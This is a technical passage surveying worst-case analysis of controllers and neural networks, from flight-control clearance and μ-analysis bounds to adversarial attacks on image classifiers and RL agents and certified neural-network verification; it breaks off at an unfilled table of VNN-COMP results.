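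The local optimiser needed fewer than 400 simulations per run. The genetic algorithm's unsuccessful runs still came within about half a degree of 36.09°, so the search error here was small. But Menon and colleagues could calculate these success rates only because they had already searched the problem exhaustively, and even then they describe the 36.09° case as the worst only as far as anyone can establish. An engineer who has completed one run on a new aircraft can't tell whether that run had a 92% or a 9% chance of success.

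An optimiser that uses slopes can also have trouble when the loss function is rough. When Varga tested pitch oscillation on HIRM+, small numerical errors made the computed slope unreliable, and his usual optimiser did somewhat worse than the plain corner check. A method that did not use slopes gave the best results but took about 2.6 times the computing time.

The industrial members of the GARTEUR group considered optimised search the most promising of the five new methods, mainly because it works for almost any criterion and can use full nonlinear simulations. According to Selier and colleagues, these members also recognised that even global methods are not guaranteed to find the worst case. Joos (2015), in *Application of Optimization-based Worst Case Analysis to Control Law Assessment in Aerospace*, points out that confidently ruling out a violation requires solving the global problem,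 which can take an enormous amount of computing.

### Grids, searches and random trials together

Engineers now often use several stand-ins in sequence. Weiser's *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (2025) describes how the German Aerospace Center (DLR) did this for HAP-ALPHA, a 136 kg uncrewed solar aircraft with a 27-metre wingspan. The first step is a grid of automated simulations covering commands, gusts and equipment faults at selected altitudes and speeds. It takes about two hours on a 16-core computer, so the developers can repeat it after every major software change. About 96% of the simulations passed. Some failures were false alarms in which the aircraft's protection software had intervened as intended. In others, gusts pushed the aircraft past its limits before the controller could recover.

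The second step is a global search over 11 parameters at once: six aerodynamic errors, the centre of gravity, the altitude, the airspeed, and the length and direction of a gust. The search found violations of three of the six limits that the DLR team tested. The worst vertical load was 2.39 g against a limit of 2 g, and the aircraft could also exceed its maximum speed or fall below its stall speed. Most of the parameters in these worst cases lay inside their ranges, but this is limited evidence against corner checks because a parameter that has no effect on the result can end up anywhere. Later random trials suggested that the aerodynamic errors had no effect in the vertical-load case.

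In the third step, the team tested four aircraft configurations, three with the aerodynamic errors and balance from the violations and one with the expected values. They ran 3,000 simulations of each with random altitudes, speeds and gusts. None of the 12,000 results was worse than the worst case the search had found for that limit. This supports the search only for those four configurations, because the simulations held the aerodynamic errors fixed and couldn't have found a worse fifth configuration. They were more useful for estimating how often a severe gust would push the aircraft past each limit. Since the vertical load hardly depended on the aerodynamic errors, Weiser concluded that retuning the controller was unlikely to help and that the operators should fly only in weaker gusts.

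Some engineers build the worst-case search into the design of the controller. In *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025), the program tunes a controller, searches for conditions where it fails, adds them to a list, and tunes again until the search finds no more. Each search includes 460 random samples. A final check uses 6,910, and if the controller fails on any of them, the program returns to tuning. All ten repetitions produced a controller that passed the final check, but the controllers' performance varied considerably because the random samples revealed the bad conditions in a different order each time.

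## Bounding a controller's stability margin from both sides

Corner checks and optimisers find bad cases but can't prove that no worse one exists. For control loops with linear equations, μ analysis can provide a proof as well as a search. Engineers calculate an upper and a lower bound on μ, and the gap between them limits how far the search can underestimate the worst case.

### What μ measures

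The analyst first divides the loop into two matrices. Δ contains the modelling errors, scaled so that a size of 1 is the largest error the analysis allows. M contains everything else, including the aircraft and its controller. Signals pass from M to Δ and back. M depends on the frequency of the signals, and its entries are complex numbers because the loop changes both the strength and timing of an oscillation.

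The loop is on the edge of instability when an oscillation can sustain itself, meaning that some signal returns unchanged after a trip through Δ and M. This happens when

det(I − MΔ) = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The size of Δ is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any signal. If Δ is diagonal, this is simply the largest error. Then

μ = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ that makes det(I − MΔ) = 0),

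or 0 if no allowed Δ does so. The stability margin is 1/μ. A loop that is stable without errors stays stable for every allowed error if μ is below 1 at all frequencies.

Suppose that at one frequency M = [[0, 4], [1, 0]], and that Δ has two unrelated complex errors, δ₁ and δ₂, on its diagonal. Then

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − 4δ₁δ₂.

If either error is zero, the determinant is 1 however large the other becomes. An engineer who varied one error at a time, as manufacturers often do when choosing parameters for a corner check, would conclude that neither mattered. But together they destabilise the loop when δ₁δ₂ = 1/4. The smallest errors that do this are both of size 1/2, so the margin is 0.5 and μ is 2. The loop is unsafe because errors half as large as those permitted can destabilise it.

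### Upper bounds from rescaling

The largest singular value of M is a quick upper bound on μ. Here it is 4, which guarantees a margin of only 0.25. The bound is too high because it allows for every Δ, including those with off-diagonal entries. One such entry could feed the output that M has amplified fourfold back to the same input, and an entry of 1/4 would then be enough to cause instability. The two errors in the example act on separate signals, so this feedback can't occur.

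The analyst can remove the excess by rescaling, which means measuring the first signal in different units. This replaces M with DMD⁻¹, where D has d and 1 on its diagonal. Changing units can't affect stability, and the determinant stays the same because D and Δ commute. But the largest singular value becomes the larger of 4d and 1/d. At d = 1/2 both equal 2, so μ is at most 2. The destabilising errors found earlier have size 1/2, so μ is also at least 2, and therefore equals 2. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas, 2025) cites a theorem that the best rescaling gives μ exactly for up to three unrelated complex errors, if each appears only once. With more errors, the upper bound can still exceed μ.

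Real errors, such as an uncertain mass, need a second matrix, G. A real error can change a signal's strength or reverse its sign, but can't otherwise shift its timing. Take a single real error δ and let M be the number i, which shifts a signal by a quarter of a cycle. Since 1 − iδ is never zero, μ is 0. But the singular value of M is 1, and rescaling a single number does nothing. The general rule that ONERA uses is that μ ≤ β if some D and G satisfy

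M\*DM + i(GM − M\*G) ≤ β²D.

M\* is the conjugate transpose of M, and for matrices "≤" means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. D must be positive and commute with Δ, while G has non-zero entries only for the real errors. In the example, D = 1 and G = 1/2 make the left side 1 − 1 = 0. The condition therefore holds for every positive β, which proves that μ is 0. Any D and G that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, so a program that stops before finding the best pair still gives a valid bound, though a less accurate one.

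### Lower bounds from search

Any Δ that destabilises the loop gives a lower bound on μ, and a smaller Δ gives a higher bound. In *Computation of μ with Real and Complex Uncertainties*, Young and Doyle (1990) turned this into a search for the largest real eigenvalue of QM, where Q is a matrix with the same structure as Δ and a size of at most 1. Their power algorithm multiplies a trial signal by M, adjusts Q to reinforce the result, and repeats until the signal settles. The resulting eigenvalue is a lower bound, but it may be only a local maximum. On 500 random problems with two real and three complex errors, the algorithm settled 96% of the time, and the lower bound averaged 96% of the upper bound.

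If the algorithm doesn't converge, its output may not be a bound. In the two-error example, if the trial vectors start with equal entries, the basic iteration alternates forever between 1.37 and 2.92, which is well above the true μ of 2. A better starting point gives 2 immediately.

Young and Doyle found that the power algorithm settled much less reliably when all the errors were real. Pole migration is an alternative for these problems. A linear system's poles are complex numbers that determine whether its motions grow or die away, and the system becomes unstable when a pole reaches the imaginary axis. Roos, Döll and Biannic (2012), in *Flight Control Laws*, first add a small complex part to each real error, which usually lets the power algorithm settle. The real part of the resulting Δ tends to put a pole close to the axis. They then calculate how each error moves that pole and solve a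 linear program for the smallest real errors that bring it onto the axis. If the pole starts too far away for this linear approximation, they move it in several short steps. The pole can cross the axis at any frequency, so a few starting frequencies are usually enough.

### Closing the gap

If the two bounds are far apart, analysts can narrow the gap with branch-and-bound, a method that neural-network verifiers also use. It splits the box of real parameters into smaller boxes and computes both bounds on μ for each one. The highest lower bound and the highest upper bound then apply to the whole box. The method can ignore any small box whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound so far, and it splits the others until the overall gap is within a chosen tolerance. With real parameters this always succeeds eventually, but the running time usually grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

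Roos and colleagues applied the method to an airliner with uncertain payload, centre of gravity and amounts of fuel in two sets of tanks. The first bounds were about 40% apart, and the upper one exceeded 1, so it couldn't guarantee stability. When they set the tolerance below 15%, the upper bound fell below 1, which proved the aircraft stable for every loading in the range.

### Peaks between grid frequencies

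These calculations apply to one frequency at a time, but the loop must be stable at every frequency. *dkpy* (2025), a paper on a Python package for robust control, explains that in practice engineers evaluate the upper bound on a grid of frequencies. If μ peaks between two grid points, the highest upper bound on the grid may be lower than the true maximum, and the supposedly guaranteed margin is then too large. The risk is especially high for flexible structures, which often have tall, narrow peaks.

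For example, suppose a loop has a single complex error and a resonance with 0.5% damping, so μ rises from 0.02 at low frequencies to 2 at the resonance. An analyst checks 100 frequencies from 0.1 to 100 radians per second, each about 7% higher than the last. If the resonance falls midway between two of them, the highest value on the grid is 0.29, even if μ is calculated exactly at every point. The analyst would report a margin of 3.4, when the true margin is 0.5.

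Missing the peak also makes the lower bound on μ less accurate, but that bound remains valid because the destabilising errors are real examples. To make the upper bound valid too, Roos and colleagues use frequency intervals. They find D and G at one frequency, raise β slightly, and work out the interval around that frequency where the same D and G are still enough to prove the raised bound. The ends of this interval come from the eigenvalues of a single matrix, so they don't need to test points in between. They remove the interval from the range, choose a frequency from what is left, and repeat until they have covered the whole range. The largest β is then an upper bound on μ at every frequency.

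### How close the bounds come in practice

ONERA compared eight lower-bound algorithms on 36 problems, including a bus steering system, a hard disk drive and the space shuttle. In 29 of the problems, all the errors were real-valued. On these, the standard power algorithm often failed to converge, especially at the frequencies where μ peaked. One form of pole migration gave the best lower bound on 26 of the 29. It took less than a second on average, excluding a biochemical network with 13 errors that each appeared 39 times, which took 47 seconds. On the other three problems, ONERA matched or improved on the best results by starting further searches where pole migration had stopped.

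The best lower bound and the upper bound were still 12.71% apart on average. ONERA then used branch-and-bound to tighten the upper bounds on the ten problems with a noticeable gap, which sometimes took a great deal of computation. The average gap over all 29 problems fell to 0.95%. Only the upper bounds had changed, so their looseness must have caused more than nine-tenths of the original gap. On these problems, the guaranteed bound made the risk look too high, and the search was nearly exact even though it came with no guarantee.

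The power algorithm worked well on the other seven problems, which included complex errors. After ONERA added grid points around each peak and restarts from random signals, the algorithm found μ exactly in all seven cases, in 1.1 seconds on average.

ONERA's researchers helped develop the winning form of pole migration, but this is little reason to doubt the accuracy figures, because anyone can check a lower bound by putting the reported Δ into the determinant. ONERA accepted a bound only if the determinant was within 10⁻⁸ of zero. The good results are also compatible with μ being NP-hard to compute.

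Even tight bounds depend on an accurate M. Guerrero and colleagues estimate a lower bound directly from experiments on the system, without building a model. In a simulation without measurement noise, their estimate matched the reference value of 3.48 from standard software. Noise with a variance of only 0.01 raised the estimate to 65.5, which is not a valid lower bound and would make the system look more dangerous than it is.

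### The falling leaf

μ analysis uses a linear model, which is accurate only for small departures from steady flight. Missing a danger that appears only in larger motions is therefore a coverage error, and tighter bounds won't fix it. The US Navy lost several F/A-18 Hornets to one such danger, the "falling leaf", in which the aircraft swings violently in roll and yaw while its angle of attack varies by tens of degrees. In 2001 engineers revised the control law so that the ailerons also responded to sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side) and its rate of change. Flight tests with aggressive manoeuvres showed that the revision suppressed the motion.

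In *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques*, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas checked whether linear analysis would have revealed the difference. In a steady 60° banked turn, the original law had a gain margin of 12.5 dB and a phase margin of 63.4°, against 12.7 dB and 64.0° for the revised law. Both easily met the usual requirements of 6 dB and 45°. For errors in the control channels, μ analysis gave both laws the same margins, 1.03 when the channels had separate errors and 0.98 when errors could mix the channels. The revised law had a larger μ margin only for errors in the aerodynamic coefficients, at 10.8 against 8.7. The team later described the revised law's advantage in some μ analyses as noticeable, so linear methods did give some indication, but these figures don't suggest that only one of the two aircraft was prone to the falling leaf.

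For the later comparison, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011), in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*, estimated each control law's region of attraction, the set of disturbed states from which the aircraft returns to steady flight. They looked for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside this region, this time for a 35° banked turn. To find an upper limit on its size, they ran up to 2 million random simulations for each law, shrinking the ellipsoid slightly whenever one ended in loss of control.

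The team proved the lower limit by finding a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the function decreases along every path inside one of its contours, any aircraft that starts inside that contour must return to steady flight. The team used polynomial functions and a program that proved the necessary inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative.

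| Source of the limit | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, function from the linearised model | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Proof, best quadratic function found | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Proof, best fourth-degree function found | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Simulation search | 2.298 | 5.895 |

These sizes are on a squared scale, so an ellipsoid twice as wide in every direction has four times the size. The first proof is valid, but the sizes it guarantees are hundreds of times too small. The fourth-degree proof took seven to eight hours for each law and gave sizes much closer to the simulation results. Its guaranteed size for the revised law, 4.299, is larger than the greatest possible size for the original law, 2.298. The revised law therefore has the larger safe ellipsoid, whatever the exact values are within these limits.

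That conclusion applies to a simplified model with seven states and cubic equations. The model leaves out actuator delays and the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. When the team simulated a fuller model from many points inside the proved ellipsoids, the aircraft always recovered. Random search was less reliable on the fuller model. For the revised law, 10,000 simulations found no failure below a size of 12.00, but the team found one at 7.13 by taking the unstable state from the simplified model and enlarging it by 10%. The random search therefore overestimated the width of the safe ellipsoid by about 30% or more.

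### Learned controllers

The polynomial method can handle only about ten states and needs equations of low degree, so it is poorly suited to large neural-network controllers. Reinforcement learning produces such controllers by having an agent try actions and learn which earn the most reward. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. An attacker could alter each sensor reading by a small fixed amount but couldn't touch the robot itself.

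Many simple attacks choose each alteration by a rule of thumb, such as changing the robot's next action as much as possible, so they may miss a small change that leads to a fall later. Zhang and colleagues point out that once the agent is trained, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. If the attacker earns a point whenever the agent loses one, finding the worst attack becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. They could solve this problem exactly in a small grid world. An agent that normally reached its goal instead stepped into a trap repeatedly, because the attacker made it believe it was one square away from its true position.

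For the robots, the adversary had to be a trained neural network, which gives only an approximate answer. The table shows average rewards over 50 runs. "Hardened" agents had extra training to keep their actions steady when the readings changed slightly. The "best simple attack" column gives the lowest reward under any of five attacks, including random noise.

| Robot and agent | No attack | Random noise | Best simple attack | Trained adversary |
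|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, hardened | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, hardened | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant, ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, hardened | 4,292 | 4,986 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, hardened | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

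Random noise reduced the ordinary Ant's reward by only 7%, and two hardened agents did better with noise than without. The best simple attack almost stopped the ordinary Ant, while the trained adversary made it walk backward. The trained adversary's advantage over the best simple attack varied widely. For the hardened Hopper it was 54 points, too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs.

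Training against a weak attack can also mislead developers. HalfCheetah agents trained against an older, simpler attack earned 5,241 in normal conditions but only 447 under the strongest of the six attacks. Agents of the same type trained against a learned adversary earned 5,417 in normal conditions and 2,170 under the strongest attack. The same change helped much less on Ant, where it raised the reward under attack only from −672 to 33. Zhang and colleagues also had to add a memory of past readings and the steadiness training to reach 3,765.

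None of these rewards comes with a proof that a better attacker couldn't push it lower. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, published later in 2021, gives a reason to expect that one could. It introduces an attack that first looks for the most damaging change in the agent's behaviour and then for sensor readings that cause it. This attack outperformed earlier ones across a range of robot simulations and Atari games.

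## Gradient attacks on image classifiers compared with exact answers

Researchers can measure how close a gradient attack on a small image classifier comes to the worst case, because an exact solver can find the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. They could not do this in the robot tests, so nobody knew how far the trained adversaries fell short of the worst possible one.

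### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss L that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The gradient of L indicates, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. The attack starts at the original image, or at a random point near it, and repeats

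x_new = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))).

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, testers often set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. After a fixed number of steps, often 100 or more, they check whether the classifier's label has changed.

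Robust accuracy is the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The share it gets wrong is a lower bound on risk, because every successful attack is a real failure. The true robust accuracy can therefore be lower than the reported figure but not higher.

A toy classifier from Xia and colleagues illustrates how PGD can miss a failure. It has two inputs, a and b, and picks the class with the highest score:

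class 0: 0.2a + 0.8b

class 1: 0.9a + 0.4b

class 2: 0.3a + 0.9b

The input (−0.5, 0.3) has correct label 0, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.15. The classifier scores class 0 at 0.14, class 2 at 0.12 and class 1 at −0.33. With steps of 0.05, PGD raises the first coordinate and lowers the second until it reaches (−0.35, 0.15). This raises cross-entropy from 0.96 to 1.00, its maximum over all allowed inputs, but class 0 still leads class 2 by 0.02. The loss rises only because class 1 gains on class 0, and class 1 is never close to having the highest score. PGD therefore misses the error at (−0.35, 0.45), also an allowed input, where class 2 scores 0.30 and class 0 scores 0.29. An attack that maximised class 2's lead over class 0 would have raised both coordinates and found this error in three steps.

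### Attacks checked against exact answers

Marro and Lombardi compared attacks with exact answers on 18 small networks, half classifying handwritten digits from MNIST and half classifying images from CIFAR-10. For about 2,250 images from each set, they used seven attacks to search for the nearest image that the network would label differently, then used a solver called MIPVerify to look for the true nearest one. An attack that overestimates the distance to that image makes the network look safer than it is. The table gives the average overestimate with the attacks on their most thorough settings.

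| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all seven, image by image | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| PGD alone | 10.98% | 19.36% |
| DeepFool alone | 21.59% | 6.11% |
| Single gradient step alone | 44.43% | 31.80% |
| Random noise alone | 414% | 1,207% |

With faster settings, the seven attacks together came within 4.65% of the exact answers on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. That run took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the full experiment, including the solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

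The pool did much better than PGD because different attacks fail on different images. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, either one alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 0%. DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current image, was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but only middling on MNIST. But variety helped only when the extra attacks were good. Dropping random noise and the single gradient step made no difference to the pool's average.

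The errors were also predictable. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight-line correction meant to keep the estimated distance at or below the true one for 99% of images. In 35 of 36 settings, the corrected distance was too high for between 0.9% and 1.3% of held-out images, and in the remaining setting it was too high for 4.1%. A tester could use such a correction to allow for the errors, but fitting it would require exact answers for similar networks.

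These results come from very small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 32% to 56% of ordinary images correctly, whereas a large network can reach 95%. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for reasonably accurate networks that the solver could still handle. They left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver did not prove it had found the nearest failure. Attacks may do worse on those cases, and on networks that are too complicated for the solver.

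A small error in distance can still affect many images if their nearest failures lie close to ε. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) therefore compares accuracies rather than distances. On one MNIST network, the exact robust accuracy was 52.40% and PGD's estimate was 54.96%, so PGD missed failures on about 2.6% of the images. An improved version of PGD lowered the estimate to 54.09%. For three other networks, the paper had only a proven lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound was 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points below PGD's estimate, so PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at most that much. All four networks had been trained to be provably robust, which may also have made them easier to attack accurately.

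### Defences that looked robust

The record on published defences is much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. It broke six completely and one partially, within the original papers' threat models. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues) still circumvented all thirteen it selected.

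| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images.

All four defences caused gradient masking, in which failures exist near the image but the gradient doesn't lead the attack to them. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute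 the gradient. This direction was slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

They needed different methods for the other defences. When a classifier resizes the image at random, the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next, so they averaged gradients over many draws. PixelDefend cleans the image with a long chain of computations before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks towards zero on the way back through the chain, so they used an approximate gradient for the cleaning step. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope from 20,000 small changes to the image and followed it with ordinary PGD.

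### Tuning a defence against its own test

Uesato and colleagues offer one explanation for why attacks came within a few per cent of the truth on some networks and missed almost everything on others. A developer who keeps adjusting a defence until the measured risk is low may have removed the failures, or may only have made them harder for that attack to find. The test result is the same in both cases, and a researcher who picks the design with the best result will tend to pick designs that mask their gradients.

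In a replication of its original test, the PixelDefend defense kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a network trained against the gradient attack PGD kept 47%. PixelDefend therefore looked more robust. An attack that doesn't use gradients then cut PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10%, but it did no better than PGD against the other network.

If this selection effect is strong, attacks should do worse on networks that developers trained against them. Marro and Lombardi's data give this some support. Averaged over their three designs for each image set, the seven-attack overestimate was 3.1% on ordinary MNIST networks and 5.2% on those trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 1.7% to 3.6%. But for a third group of networks, which were trained against PGD and also changed to make them easier to solve exactly, it averaged 3.9% on MNIST and only 1.3% on CIFAR-10. The largest overestimate on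 thorough settings was 8.8%, far less severe than the collapse of the published defences.

Uesato and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack on their PGD-trained network to look for failures that PGD had missed. It found them on only 0.2% of the images. Training against a strong attack therefore doesn't seem to make that attack miss many failures, at least in an ordinary network.

Training against a weak attack is riskier. A network using thermometer encoding was trained against its developers' own attack, which handled the encoding poorly. Its accuracy under the stronger attack was 30%, worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Networks trained against a single gradient step can also learn to mask their gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a paper on detecting gradient masking, cites the explanation that a network can do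 well in such training if a straight line approximates its loss badly, because a single step then goes the wrong way.

Lee and Chandrakasan found that masking can also arise without any tuning, in ordinary networks that nobody had tried to defend. Some were so confident in their answers that the loss rounded to almost zero, and the gradient became useless. One CIFAR-10 network kept 6.26% accuracy under PGD, but only 0.07% after they corrected the attack for this and for abrupt changes inside the network. Masking can distort comparisons between designs. In one test, a network 16 times wider than another appeared about 10 percentage points more robust, but the advantage shrank to 0.4 points under the corrected attack.

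The selection effect probably explains part of the difference, but it also matters whether the defence contains a component that spoils gradients and whether the tester adapts the attack to it. The networks in the exact study had no such component, and Marro and Lombardi spent about three months tuning their attacks. They also chose networks that a solver could handle, which is a selection effect in the opposite direction. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would add something like k-Winners-Take-All to a small network, solve it exactly, and compare the answer with the original attack's result.

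### CLEVER and the staircase

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest failure without running an attack. If the correct class leads another class by g, and the lead can't shrink by more than L per unit of change to the image, then no change smaller than g/L can make the other class win. For example, if g is 2 and L is 10, the image must change by at least 0.2 for the other class to win.

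L is usually too hard to compute for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They sample batches of random points near the image and measure the gradient at each point. They then keep the largest gradient from each batch and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard curve for maxima that have a finite upper limit. They use the fitted distribution's upper limit as their estimate of L, so the estimate can be higher than any gradient they sampled.

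Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In his counterexample, a staircase function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit of brightness before passing it to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The network works almost as before, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER estimates a maximum slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust.

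CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite bound on their slope, which rules out a staircase function, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with short, steep ramps. If the function had a single input variable and the ramps took up one ten-millionth of each step, 200,000 random samples would miss all of them about 98% of the time. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect by accident, and CLEVER gives no warning when it happens.

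Weng and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is for designers who know how their network processes an image. These designers can skip a rounding step when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with up to 100 images and randomly chosen target classes. Preprocessing didn't inflate the average score, which was 0.356 without it, 0.262 with coarser colours and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

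The reply deals only with masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case, and his concern about unnoticed masking still stands. Even when CLEVER works as intended, its score isn't a certificate. On a small CIFAR-10 network, CLEVER estimated an average distance to failure of 0.049 for random target classes, while an attack found failures at an average distance of 0.264. The true average can't be above 0.264, but CLEVER doesn't prove that it is at least 0.049.

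### Standard ensembles and rankings

Most testers now use fixed attack suites instead of PGD alone. The best known is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification, and the fourth doesn't use gradients.

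*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks individual attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and limited how many times each could query the network. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the results, lists APGD among the four attacks that consistently did best, along with σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD.

The quality of the code mattered as much as the choice of attack. APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the loss function and the number of restarts. A developer who used the second library could greatly overestimate a network's robustness without tuning anything.

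AttackBench calls its score "optimality", but the comparison is with the best attack known. For each image it takes the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. It then plots how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows, both for this combined attack and for the one being ranked. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*),

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the change at which the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero, and A and A\* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. Suppose a network starts at 100% accuracy, and the combined attack brings it down in a straight line to zero at ε₀ = 0.1. Then A\* is 0.05. An attack that lowers accuracy half as fast has an area of 0.075 and scores 50%. An attack that matches the combined one scores 100%, even if every image has an undiscovered failure at half the distance.

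An attack that scores well on ordinary networks may still fail against a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Marro and Lombardi have released their images and exact solutions as the UG100 dataset. Researchers can use it to measure how far a new attack is from the true optimum, but only on networks small enough for the solver.

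## Certified upper bounds for neural networks and their limits

Attacks give only a lower bound on a network's risk, while a certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no allowed input produces a given failure. Programs called verifiers look for certificates by replacing the network with a simpler description that covers everything the network can do and usually some things it can't. A simpler description makes the proof faster, but the bound tends to overstate the risk more.

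### From intervals to branch-and-bound

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose high values of y are dangerous. An attack that tries x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 finds y = 2, the true maximum.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to get an upper bound, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum. The two ReLUs can't both reach 2 at once, because the first does so only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x₂.

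Splitting the range of x₂ recovers some of this information. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the bound is 3. The other half also gives 3, by symmetry. Four equal pieces give 2.5, and k equal pieces give 2 + 2/k. The number of pieces needed therefore depends on how close the true maximum is to the safety limit. Two pieces are enough to prove that y stays below 3.5, but proving a limit of 2.02 requires a hundred, and no finite number can prove a limit of exactly 2.

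A linear relaxation keeps track of shared inputs by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the relaxation proves 3 without any splitting.

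Branch-and-bound, which control engineers use to tighten bounds on μ, can also split on whether a ReLU is active. This removes the relaxation error for that unit, because an active ReLU passes on its input unchanged and an inactive one outputs 0. Suppose the safety limit is 2.5. The relaxed bound of 3 is too high to prove that y stays within the limit, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU. If that unit is inactive, y is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so the verifier can drop this branch. If it is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on the second ReLU. Then y equals either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2, which completes the proof after three cases. A network with n ReLUs can have 2^n cases, so a verifier is only practical if it can drop most of them early.

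### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In each instance, a tool receives a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or produce a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the previous year's results. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, won both times. The table gives its results on the main track.

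| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
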